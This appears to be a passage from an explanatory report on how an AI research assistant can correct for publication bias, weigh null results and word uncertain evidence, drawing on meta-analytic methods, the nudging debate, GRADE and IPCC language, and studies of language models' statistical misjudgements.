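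Lee argues that language models have made records of failed experiments worth publishing. Leaving them unpublished was reasonable when finding someone else's failed experiment took more work than repeating it. Models can now search and compare huge numbers of reports, which makes finding one much easier. Failed experiments may also be useful for training models. Lee cites research in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions.

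But writing up failures takes as much work as before, although reading them takes less, and most of the null results in Franco's sample were never written up. Lee acknowledges the extra work, as well as the risks of helping competitors and complicating intellectual property. Researchers have little reason to accept that work and those risks unless hiring and promotion committees give them credit for it.

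Many careless reports could even make searches worse. An experiment may fail because the effect doesn't exist or because the method was wrong, and a short report might not show which. Lee would therefore label each failure as a flawed method, a sound null result or unclear, and would count studies that were too small as flawed methods. Lee has not tested whether people would apply these labels consistently.

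To test whether the records help, Lee proposes having models predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials after reading about related successes, related failures or both. Lee expects models that read only about successes to predict worse than models that read nothing. That result would be strong evidence that a one-sided search does harm.

### What current tools offer

Elicit documents several of these measures. It searches 138 million papers and 545,000 registered trials. In October 2025 it added keyword searches of PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, which make it easier to search for null results directly. Elicit's *Help Center* also describes full-text screening and a browser extension that retrieves papers through a library's subscriptions. The extension matters because Elicit answers from the abstract alone when it has no open-access text, according to an undated email to users from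 the company's Shahid Ahmad. The help center's index lists no article on retractions.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a research system of the same name that searches 45 million papers and uses feedback on its own drafts to improve their accuracy, coverage and citations. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), experts preferred reviews from the system's two versions to human-written ones 51% and 70% of the time, mainly for their breadth and depth. These preferences are weak evidence that the system finds null results, because even an expert may not notice which papers are missing.

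Consensus has a meter that summarises how the papers it finds answer a yes-or-no question, so any bias in its search will also bias the meter. The citation tool scite classifies each citation of a paper as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning it. An assistant could start from a famous positive study and follow the contrasting citations to later papers that failed to confirm it. This would partly avoid citation bias, because a failed replication normally cites the original study even if hardly anyone cites the replication. It depends on scite classifying the citations correctly.

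## How can an assistant correct for studies it cannot see?

Even a perfect search misses experiments that nobody wrote up. An assistant can still estimate how much they matter, because selective publication changes how much a published result should count and often leaves a pattern in the published results. These estimates all depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and those assumptions can affect the estimate more than the data do.

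### How much should one published result count?

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of reaching significance if an effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real (0.80 / 0.05), so by Bayes' rule a reader should multiply the odds that the effect is real by 16. A reader who initially gave the effect a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

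That is correct if the reader would have seen the study whatever it found. Now suppose that every significant result reaches a journal but only a fifth of null results do:

| Outcome | If the effect is real | If there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, published | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Null, published | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 |
| Any published result | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Significant share of published results | 0.80 / 0.84 = 0.952 | 0.05 / 0.24 = 0.208 |

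A published paper on a real effect has a 95% chance of reporting a significant result, and a published paper on a nonexistent effect still has a 21% chance. A significant result therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by only 0.952 / 0.208, or about 4.6. A reader who started at 20% should move to about 53%. With the publication rates in Franco's sample, 62% for strong results and 21% for null results, the multiplier would be nearly 7.

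The smaller multiplier applies when nobody knows how many attempts the paper represents. If only one team ever tested the hypothesis, there are no hidden failures and the multiplier is still 16. Trial registries are worth searching because unreported trials can change this result. If a registry lists two similar trials that finished but never reported, and both were null, each multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21. Together, the three trials give 16 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.7, which is slight evidence against the effect.

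Published null results deserve more weight than they would if every study were published, because null results on real effects rarely get into print. In the table, a published null result divides the odds that an effect is real by about 17, compared with about 5 under full publication.

Flexible analysis weakens the evidence even more than the filter does. If researchers measure five unrelated outcomes and report the best, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 23%, and the multiplier falls from 4.6 to about 1.6. An assistant can't know these rates exactly, so the numbers are a guide to how sceptical it should be. They apply only to whether an effect exists, and estimating its size takes other methods.

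### Looking for gaps among the small studies

In a funnel plot, missing small studies leave a gap on one side, and the *trim-and-fill* method fills it. It removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, and finds their centre. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each, and averages everything.

Trim-and-fill assumes that a complete literature would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the ones with the lowest effects. In practice, whether a study is published depends mostly on statistical significance, and trim-and-fill usually corrects too little. It also adds no studies when the missing ones had samples as large as the published ones, as with the older antidepressants.

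*PET-PEESE* uses regression instead. Small studies need a bigger effect to reach significance, so under selective publication the published effects grow with the standard error. The *precision-effect test* (PET) fits a straight line to this relationship, giving precise studies more weight, and extends the line to a standard error of zero. This gives the estimate for an infinitely large study, which wouldn't need to overestimate the effect by chance to reach significance. PEESE uses the square of the standard error, so its fitted curve flattens out among the larger studies.

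The invented puzzle experiments show why there are two versions. Suppose a literature has equal numbers of published studies with 100, 400 and 800 participants, and all of them found significant, positive results. With a true effect of 0.2, their average effects are 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. These are the estimates the methods would give on average:

| True effect | Ordinary weighted average | PET | PEESE |
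|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Analysts usually run PET first, since it is right when there is no effect. If PET finds a significant effect, they switch to PEESE, which is nearly right when there is one. With few studies, PET can easily miss a real effect, and the analyst is then left with an estimate of 0.07 when the true effect is 0.2.

PET-PEESE assumes that small studies find larger effects only because of bias. But researchers might give 40 patients intensive therapy in one study and send 4,000 a leaflet in another. If the therapy works better, the regression removes the real difference as if it were bias. However, *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* concludes that PET-PEESE removes selection bias effectively under conditions typical of correlational research in psychology.

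### Modelling the filter

A *selection model* describes the publication filter directly. The simplest common version has three unknowns: the average true effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and how likely a null result is to be published compared with a significant one. Software finds the values that make the published results most probable. If null results are a fifth as likely to be published, researchers obtained about five for each one in print. A literature with 40 significant results and 10 null ones would then come from about 90 studies.

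The model estimates the filter's strength mainly from a sudden drop in the number of results just short of significance. It usually assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It also assumes that studies are either published unchanged or missing. Reanalysing a result until p falls from 0.07 to 0.04 breaks the second assumption, because the study is published with a different p-value.

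*Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (RoBMA) avoids relying on one correction method by fitting many models to the same studies. Some models assume no average effect, while others allow one. They correct for unseen studies with a selection model, with PET or PEESE, or not at all. RoBMA then averages the models' estimates, giving the most weight to the models that predict the data best. It also reports a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well the data fit no average effect and some average effect. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect is strong evidence, while a factor near 1 means that the data barely favour either possibility. The method assumes that at least one of its models is roughly right.

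### Shrinking a single result

All of these methods need a collection of studies, but people often ask an assistant about one new paper. In that case the assistant can use *shrinkage*, which pulls a surprising estimate towards what similar studies usually find. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, worked out what is usual in medicine from 23,551 trial results in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They estimated that a result just reaching significance overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. If such a trial reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, about 3 would be a better guess.

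Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a blog post by some of RoBMA's developers, gives a more drastic example. A sleep study sent teenagers text messages reminding them to go to bed, and found an effect of 1.18 among just 20 of them. Similar interventions had an average effect of 0.005 after correction, with a standard deviation of 0.117 between studies. The standard error for 20 people is roughly 0.48, so the new result gets a weight of

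0.117² / (0.117² + 0.48²) ≈ 0.056.

The shrunken estimate is 0.056 × 1.18 + 0.944 × 0.005, or about 0.07.

Shrinkage assumes that the new study resembles the ones used for comparison. A drug trial is a reasonable match for the Cochrane collection, but a psychology experiment may not be. Cochrane reviews also rely heavily on published trials, so this kind of shrinkage corrects for luck in the new study's result but does not fully correct for missing trials.

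### The dispute over nudging

A nudge, such as a reminder or automatic enrolment in a pension, changes how people encounter a choice without removing options or changing the financial incentives much. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, or 0.43 after they corrected errors in the data. They noticed a lopsided funnel plot and tested what severe publication bias would do to the average. They thought the plot only partly supported the assumption of severe bias, so they kept the average that was not adjusted for it as their main result.

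Other researchers then corrected the same data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used RoBMA, and Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other methods:

| Treatment of the data | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 |
| Assuming moderate publication bias | 0.31 |
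| Assuming severe publication bias | 0.08 |
| RoBMA, one estimate per study | 0.11 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.08 |
| Average of the adequately powered studies | 0.07 |
| RoBMA, all estimates | 0.04 |
| Selection model | −0.01 |

Mertens and colleagues confirmed in their published reply that publication bias is a problem in the nudging literature, according to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*. Their original paper had also said the true effect was probably smaller than their estimate.

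Maier's team chose a title that is easy to misread. Their Bayes factor for the full data was 0.95, which favoured neither an effect nor its absence. With one estimate per study, the data favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. Bayesian Spectacles concedes that "no overall evidence" would have been a better title, since the analysis allowed for the possibility that some nudges work.

A more basic objection is that the average may be meaningless. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the studies with the most extreme results on food. The largest effect, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment that moved vegetarian dishes to a separate section of a menu. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, said it involved no nudging. Simmons and colleagues also found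 it implausible that every financial nudge has an effect of exactly zero, as the RoBMA results for that category imply.

Maier's team answers that an average still helps a policymaker decide whether to use more nudges in general. The team estimates that only 21.5% of the academic nudges have true effects above 0.3. Their defence of the average is fair for that general decision, but the average wouldn't help someone choose between specific nudges, such as a reminder and a smaller plate.

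The latest challenge is to the assumption that the effects of nudges follow a bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, yet the corrected models put the average near zero with a wide spread on both sides. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, these models imply that nearly half of all nudges backfire and that most of those results are missing. Alternatively, most nudges may have a tiny positive effect and a few a large one. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, so the near-zero average depends partly on the assumed curve.

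Replication Index's preferred average includes only the positive effects, and its own method estimates that average at 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60). This isn't a good forecast for a new nudge, because nobody knows in advance whether the nudge's true effect will be positive. Even if true effects were scattered evenly around zero, the positive ones would still have a positive average.

### What the complete records showed

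Two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, kept records of every trial they ran. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials from academic journals. On average, the journal trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points, while the units' trials raised it by 1.4 points.

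These figures can be put on the same scale as the meta-analyses. According to the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos, about 26% of people in the journal trials' control groups took the action, compared with 17% in the units' trials. A standard conversion then gives effects of roughly d = 0.23 in the journals and 0.05 in the complete records. The second figure is close to RoBMA's 0.04, but this is partly a coincidence, because the government units mostly sent letters and emails, while academics more often used face-to-face contact. The units also rarely got to change a default, which tends to have a larger effect.

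The working paper also uses a selection model. Papers whose best result had only just reached significance were more than four times as common as papers whose best result had fallen just short. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Correcting for this cut the average in the journals from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. They had to replace the usual bell curve with a more flexible distribution because the bell curve would have biased the estimate, which supports the complaint from Replication Index.

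The final version of *RCTs to Scale* attributes about 70% of the gap between the effects reported in journals and those found by nudge units to selective publication and small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Some of those differences could also bias a PET-PEESE correction. For example, face-to-face nudges tend to have small samples and may really work better than letters, but PET-PEESE could attribute their larger effects to selective publication.

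Forecasters' median guess for the units' average effect was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Forecasters who run nudges professionally guessed 1.95 points. An assistant that has learned mainly from journals would probably overestimate the effect as the other forecasters did.

Some evidence also suggests that the strongest corrections go too far. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge studies with an average effect of 0.23 before any correction. That may still be too high, because preregistered studies can go unpublished too. The average effect of academic nudges is probably well below 0.43, but the evidence doesn't show that it is zero.

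### Testing the corrections themselves

The true effect in a real literature is usually unknown, so researchers have tested the corrections on simulated ones. In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) simulated literatures under 432 combinations of conditions, varying the true effect, how much it differed between studies, the number of studies, the strength of publication bias and the amount of flexible analysis. They then checked how close each method came to the true effect.

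No method was best in every condition. An ordinary meta-analysis did best when there was no publication bias, even with some flexibility in how studies were analyzed. R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, by a member of the team, reports that with publication bias, both the ordinary average and trim-and-fill had false positive rates approaching 100%. So even after trim-and-fill, a literature can appear to show an effect that doesn't exist. Carter and colleagues recommend running several methods, considering where each one fails, and reporting how the conclusion depends on the conditions.

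Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) argues that running many corrections often produces inconsistent results and no clear conclusion, and recommends checking each method's assumptions instead. The two approaches can be combined by leaving methods whose assumptions clearly fail out of the range. Flexible analysis is a problem for all of the methods. In simulations for Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), it made the corrected estimates too low by 0.1 to 0.2, which is as large as many of the disputed effects.

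In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) used real data from 15 psychology topics that each had both a meta-analysis and a large replication across many laboratories. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications, and 12 of the 15 pairs differed significantly. Correcting the meta-analyses with trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE or a selection model did not substantially improve the match. PET-PEESE lowered the estimates, but it also missed more of the effects that the replications had confirmed.

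This is the most discouraging evidence about the corrections, though it covers only 15 topics. A replication also tests one procedure, while a meta-analysis may cover dozens, so some of the gap between their results could reflect real differences between procedures. Ego depletion, for example, was close to zero with short tasks but not with long ones. *No Need to Choose*, a later paper by RoBMA's developers, tested their method against multi-laboratory replications and reported that averaging across corrections had advantages over relying on one.

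However, averaging doesn't always remove the need to choose. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied RoBMA to 144 estimates of how well information, social comparisons and similar measures encourage greener behaviour. The uncorrected average was 0.093 in the desired direction. RoBMA reduced it to zero, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 in favour of no average effect.

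Nearly all the weight in that average went to PET. When Hardaker and colleagues removed PET and PEESE and kept the selection models, the estimate was 0.064 and the Bayes factor fell to 0.776. For someone who began with even odds, the probability of no average effect would be 98% with all the models and 44% without those two. Hardaker's team has some reason to trust PET here, because they judged from a funnel plot that it fitted the data well. An assistant that reported only the 98% would still hide how much that figure depends on one assumption.

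### Can an assistant do the meta-analysis itself?

An assistant could apply these corrections on request, but it first has to extract the right numbers from the papers. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models extracted hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of studies. The models took less than an hour in total to do work that would take one person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. Their accuracy was high for some types of information and low for others.

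*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 earlier comparisons of generative AI with human reviewers. The models got between 4% and 31% of extracted data wrong, with a median of 14%. They were models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the figures probably overstate the error rates of current ones. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) found 222 studies of such tools published up to early 2025, but few had tried them in real reviews.

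A single mistake can distort an estimate more than a careful correction improves it. In the invented puzzle experiment, the groups differed by 50 seconds and the standard deviation was 250, for an effect of 0.2. Papers often report the standard error of each group's average instead, which here would be about 35 seconds. An assistant that mistook this for the standard deviation would calculate an effect of 1.4. It could catch the mistake by working out the p-value its numbers imply. An effect of 1.4 with 100 people would have a p-value far below 0.001, but the paper reports 0.32.

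Checks like this wouldn't have caught the problem with the pasta study. Replication Index explains that many customers finished their plates, so they had the same score, which made the standard deviation unusually small and the effect of 3.08 unusually large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Someone has to read the study to notice this, or that the study isn't about nudging.

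Macnamara adds that a model given only the main article will miss details in the supplement, and that a researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt may steer the model towards agreement. In the test of eight models, combining several models was more accurate than using one. A sensible procedure would therefore have two different models extract the numbers independently, and a person check any disagreements and the most extreme effects.

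### Which correction should an assistant use?

When a complete record of the studies exists, an assistant should use it instead of correcting for missing ones. Regulators' files, the nudge units' archives and sets of registered reports are all such records. An ordinary average of the studies in them is usually the best estimate.

An assistant should shrink the estimated effect from a single significant result by default. In medicine, it can use the Cochrane-based method and give both figures: "The trial reports a 5-point reduction, but estimates this close to the significance threshold are usually too large, and 3 points is more likely." In fields without a suitable collection of past studies, it can still say that the effect is probably smaller than reported, but it shouldn't invent a precise correction.

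For a meta-analysis of reasonably similar studies, the assistant should show a range. It should run a selection model and PET-PEESE, add RoBMA if it can, and choose these methods before seeing what they give. Trim-and-fill can help show that a literature is lopsided, but its estimate is too unreliable to serve as the correction. For nudging, the result might read:

> Published studies of nudges report an average effect of 0.43, which is probably much too high. Corrections for missing studies give between −0.01 and 0.11, depending on their assumptions, while preregistered studies average 0.23. In the complete records of two US government teams, nudges led about 1.4 more people in every 100 to act. Individual nudges vary a great deal, so trials of the one you have in mind would be more useful than these averages.

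Sometimes the assistant can only give a warning. Clark and colleagues didn't test for publication bias because they had fewer than ten studies of each task, and ten is a common minimum. PET-PEESE also works poorly if all the studies are about the same size, and no method can make an average meaningful if the studies are too different to combine. In those cases the assistant should give the uncorrected figure, say that it is probably too high, and explain why it can't say by how much. None of these methods detects fabricated data, so a corrected estimate still depends on the quality of the studies behind it.

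## How should weak evidence and null results be worded?

An assistant's wording has to convey both an estimate and roughly how far to trust it. "Reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce" are claims of different strength, and "no significant difference" is easily misreported as "it doesn't work". Medical reviewers and climate scientists have developed standard wording that an assistant can borrow, but experiments on readers suggest that the words need numbers beside them.

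### How GRADE rates evidence

GRADE is short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain how it works. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, typically by one level for each serious problem they find:

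- flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that differ between studies for no clear reason (inconsistency)
- patients, treatments or outcomes that don't quite match the question (indirectness)
- a wide confidence interval or very few events (imprecision)
- signs that some results went unpublished (publication bias)

They can also raise the rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of producing it.

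Each outcome gets its own certainty rating. In one of the handbook's examples, compression stockings on long flights cut symptomless deep vein clots from about 10 in every 1,000 passengers to 1, with high certainty. The stockings also reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is a very large effect, but its certainty is low because nobody had validated the swelling measure and the people using it knew who had worn stockings.

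Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turned the ratings into standard sentences. The verb phrase gives the size of the effect and a single qualifier gives the certainty:

| Certainty | If there is an effect | If there is little or none |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces falls | X results in little to no difference in falls |
| Moderate | X probably reduces falls | X probably results in little to no difference in falls |
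| Low | X may reduce falls | X may result in little to no difference in falls |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on falls | Same |

The team tested draft sentences on people who produce or use systematic reviews. "Probably" caused few problems, but low certainty was harder to express. At least half of the respondents rejected "likely", "appears" and "suggests" for low certainty, and some pointed out that "may" can be read as "may or may not". The team still kept "the evidence suggests" as an option. Respondents also found multiple qualifiers confusing, so "may reduce falls slightly" is better than "could possibly have some potential to reduce falls".

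Santesso and colleagues also warn against stock phrases such as "limited evidence" and "no evidence to support". The second phrase could describe either ten large trials that found no effect or a question nobody has studied.

An assistant that used these sentences would usually have to include the qualifier. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) examined 1,567 interventions that Cochrane reviewers had compared with placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 158 (10.1%) had high-certainty evidence for the main outcome. For 87 (5.6%), the evidence was high-certainty, the benefit was statistically significant and the reviewers judged the intervention effective. For most of the others, the best rating for any outcome was moderate (30%), low (34%) or very low (24%).

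Only 52 interventions, about 3%, had high-certainty evidence and showed no significant benefit. For most of the rest, the evidence isn't strong enough to be sure either way. A hurried reader could still wrongly conclude that about 94% of treatments don't work, even though the paper's full title includes the words "according to high quality evidence". Reviewers had measured harms for only 37% of the interventions, so if a review doesn't mention side effects, an assistant shouldn't treat that as evidence of safety.

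### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales, *confidence* and *likelihood*. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines confidence as a judgement about the evidence and how well it agrees, from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%.

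A coin toss shows why it helps to report both likelihood and confidence. The chance of heads is 50%, and anyone can state that with very high confidence. Nobody knows whether an untested supplement works, but that doesn't make the chance 50%. The guidance tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If they give a likelihood without stating their confidence, readers should take the confidence to be high or very high. Authors also have to keep a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each judgement, which is a good habit for an assistant too.

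The system is difficult to apply. *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that IPCC authors used the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. Different organisations also use the same words differently. "Likely" signals moderate certainty in a Cochrane review but means a probability of at least 66% in an IPCC report, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists NATO's range for the word as 60–90%. An assistant that copies "likely" from several reports into one answer may be making several different claims, so it should translate them into one scheme first.

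### What readers take from the words

Readers don't interpret probability terms such as "very likely" as writers intend. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each probability term. Their numbers differed significantly from the official ones, even when they had the IPCC's guidelines. A later study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. It found that lay people interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC means, so they take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" a higher one.

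Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people interpreted one term, apparently "very unlikely", as a 41% chance on average, though it officially means 10% or less. That average may not describe a typical reader. If some people answer 10% and others misread the question and answer 90%, the average lands near the middle. But people do differ widely in how they interpret such terms. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, "likely" might mean at least a 50% chance to one person and at least 75% to another.

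The European Food Safety Authority notes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that printing a table to convert words like "likely" into numbers helps only slightly. An assistant can easily follow Budescu's (2016) recommendation to put the numbers in the sentence instead, as in "likely (65–75%)", with a narrower range where the data justify one.

An assistant may lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty around a fact or statistic reduced trust only a little, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and giving a numerical range barely reduced it.

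*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) describes two other experiments, which tested answers from language models. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated less when the wording matched the model's own confidence. If length alone reassures readers, a paragraph of caveats at the end could partly undo its own effect by making the answer longer, so the qualifier belongs in the sentence that makes the claim.

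In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

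First-person wording seems to conflict with Santesso's survey, where respondents thought readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain" and preferred "the evidence is uncertain". But it suits doubts about the assistant's own search or memory, while impersonal wording is better for weak studies. "I'm not sure" would be misleading if the assistant had read everything and the trials were too small.

### Two kinds of null result

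A null result is *inconclusive* if its confidence interval includes effects large enough to matter, and *informative* if the interval excludes them. Both kinds have p-values above 0.05, so "not statistically significant" doesn't distinguish between them.

To tell an inconclusive null result from one that rules out an important effect, someone has to decide how large an effect matters. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, use the *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that patients would consider important. One example compares a reduced dose of steroids with the standard dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. There were 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients on the reduced dose, but the confidence interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. If a difference of 10 deaths matters, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm,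 so the result is inconclusive. Guyatt and colleagues lower the certainty of the evidence by two levels.

In an example from Santesso's survey, an intervention led to 2 more hip fractures per 1,000 people, with an interval from 2 fewer to 6 more. If the smallest difference that matters is 10 per 1,000, this null result is informative, and "little to no difference" describes it fairly. If the smallest that matters is 5, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes 6 more.

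GRADE's wording for the vasculitis result is that the lower dose "may" reduce deaths by an important amount. This follows the rules, but the interval also includes an increase in deaths, so an assistant should add that the lower dose may increase them.

Significant results can need the same care. In another example from Guyatt's team, steroids for pneumonia led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the evidence has no other problems, an assistant can write that steroids reduce deaths. But it should write only that they *probably* prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because the interval includes smaller benefits.

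*Equivalence testing* is a formal way to look for an informative null. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that there is no effect and check whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, they assume instead that the effect is large enough to matter. Before seeing the data, they choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one assuming that the effect is at or above the upper margin and the other that it is at or below the lower. If the data contradict both assumptions, the effect is probably too small to matter. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins.

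The 2021 ego-depletion project found an effect of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.04, so its 90% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.13. The result would have passed an equivalence test with margins of −0.2 and 0.2 but failed one with margins of −0.1 and 0.1, which is why researchers have to choose the margins in advance. The invented puzzle experiment with 100 people couldn't have passed even with the wider margins, because its standard error of 0.2 gives a 90% interval about 0.66 wide and those margins are only 0.4 apart.

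A result can also be statistically significant but negligible, like the project's 0.08 with nobody excluded. Calling it "significant" would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

### The breast cancer trial

Yun and colleagues used cancer trials to test how susceptible models are to spin, and one of those trials shows how easily a null result gets misreported. The trial compared "treatment A" with "comparator B" in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again.

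The *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast events happen in two groups, was 0.92 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43). At any given time, among women whose cancer had not yet progressed, the rate of progression was 8% lower on treatment A than on comparator B. The interval runs from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one.

In the original abstract, the researchers wrote that treatment A was "as effective as" comparator B. This claim of equivalence needs a margin. Suppose the researchers had decided in advance that hazard ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 were too close to 1 to matter. The 90% interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.10, so the claim would narrowly fail, because A could still be usefully better. The weaker claim that A is not much worse than B would pass. But neither version of the abstract gives a margin, and choosing one after seeing the interval would prove little.

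Writing "Treatment A does not work" is a worse mistake. The trial compared Treatment A with another treatment rather than a placebo, so it couldn't show whether either one works better than nothing. In both groups, 17.5% of the women had a measurable response.

"There was no difference" presents a failure to detect a difference as proof that none exists. The best estimate is a small advantage for treatment A, and the interval includes a fairly large one. Boutron's group rewrote the text to remove the spin, but their version has a milder form of the same problem. It states that treatment A "was not more effective", which the trial didn't establish. This made the neutral text slightly too negative, which may explain some of the drop in the models' ratings between the two versions.

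The medians can also mislead. Half the women on treatment A had progressed by 5.4 months, compared with 3.4 months on comparator B. A headline of "two months longer" would probably make the overall difference look larger than it was, because a steady 8% reduction in the rate of progression would raise a median of 3.4 months only to about 3.7.

An assistant could summarise the main result in one sentence:

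> This trial of 400 women did not show whether treatment A delays progression better than comparator B. The rate of progression was 8% lower with A, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher.

If there is room, the assistant can add that responses lasted longer with treatment A (ratio 1.35, interval 1.10 to 1.67). It should label this as a secondary outcome, because the original abstract used results like these to make a null trial sound favourable.

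### Just above and just below 0.05

Models have made a similar mistake when only the p-value changed. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running each question 100 times for every p-value. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on Drug A, or that this was impossible to determine.

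A p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.051 are practically the same evidence. If nothing was known about the drugs beforehand, the chance that Drug A is better is roughly 1 minus half the p-value, which gives 97.55% in one case and 97.45% in the other. Yet every version of ChatGPT and most of the Gemini and Claude models favoured Drug A much more readily when p was just below 0.05. McShane and colleagues count "more likely" as the correct answer throughout. A cautious statistician might defend "cannot be determined", but would have to give that answer for both p-values.

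Another, purely descriptive question asked which of two groups of cancer patients had lived longer, when one had lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5. In 1,566 of 3,000 runs of one form of this question, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the groups were no different.

Giving the models the American Statistical Association's advice not to rely on a threshold didn't help, and arguably made things worse. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, also changed its answers at the 0.05 threshold, both when predicting recovery and when recommending a drug.

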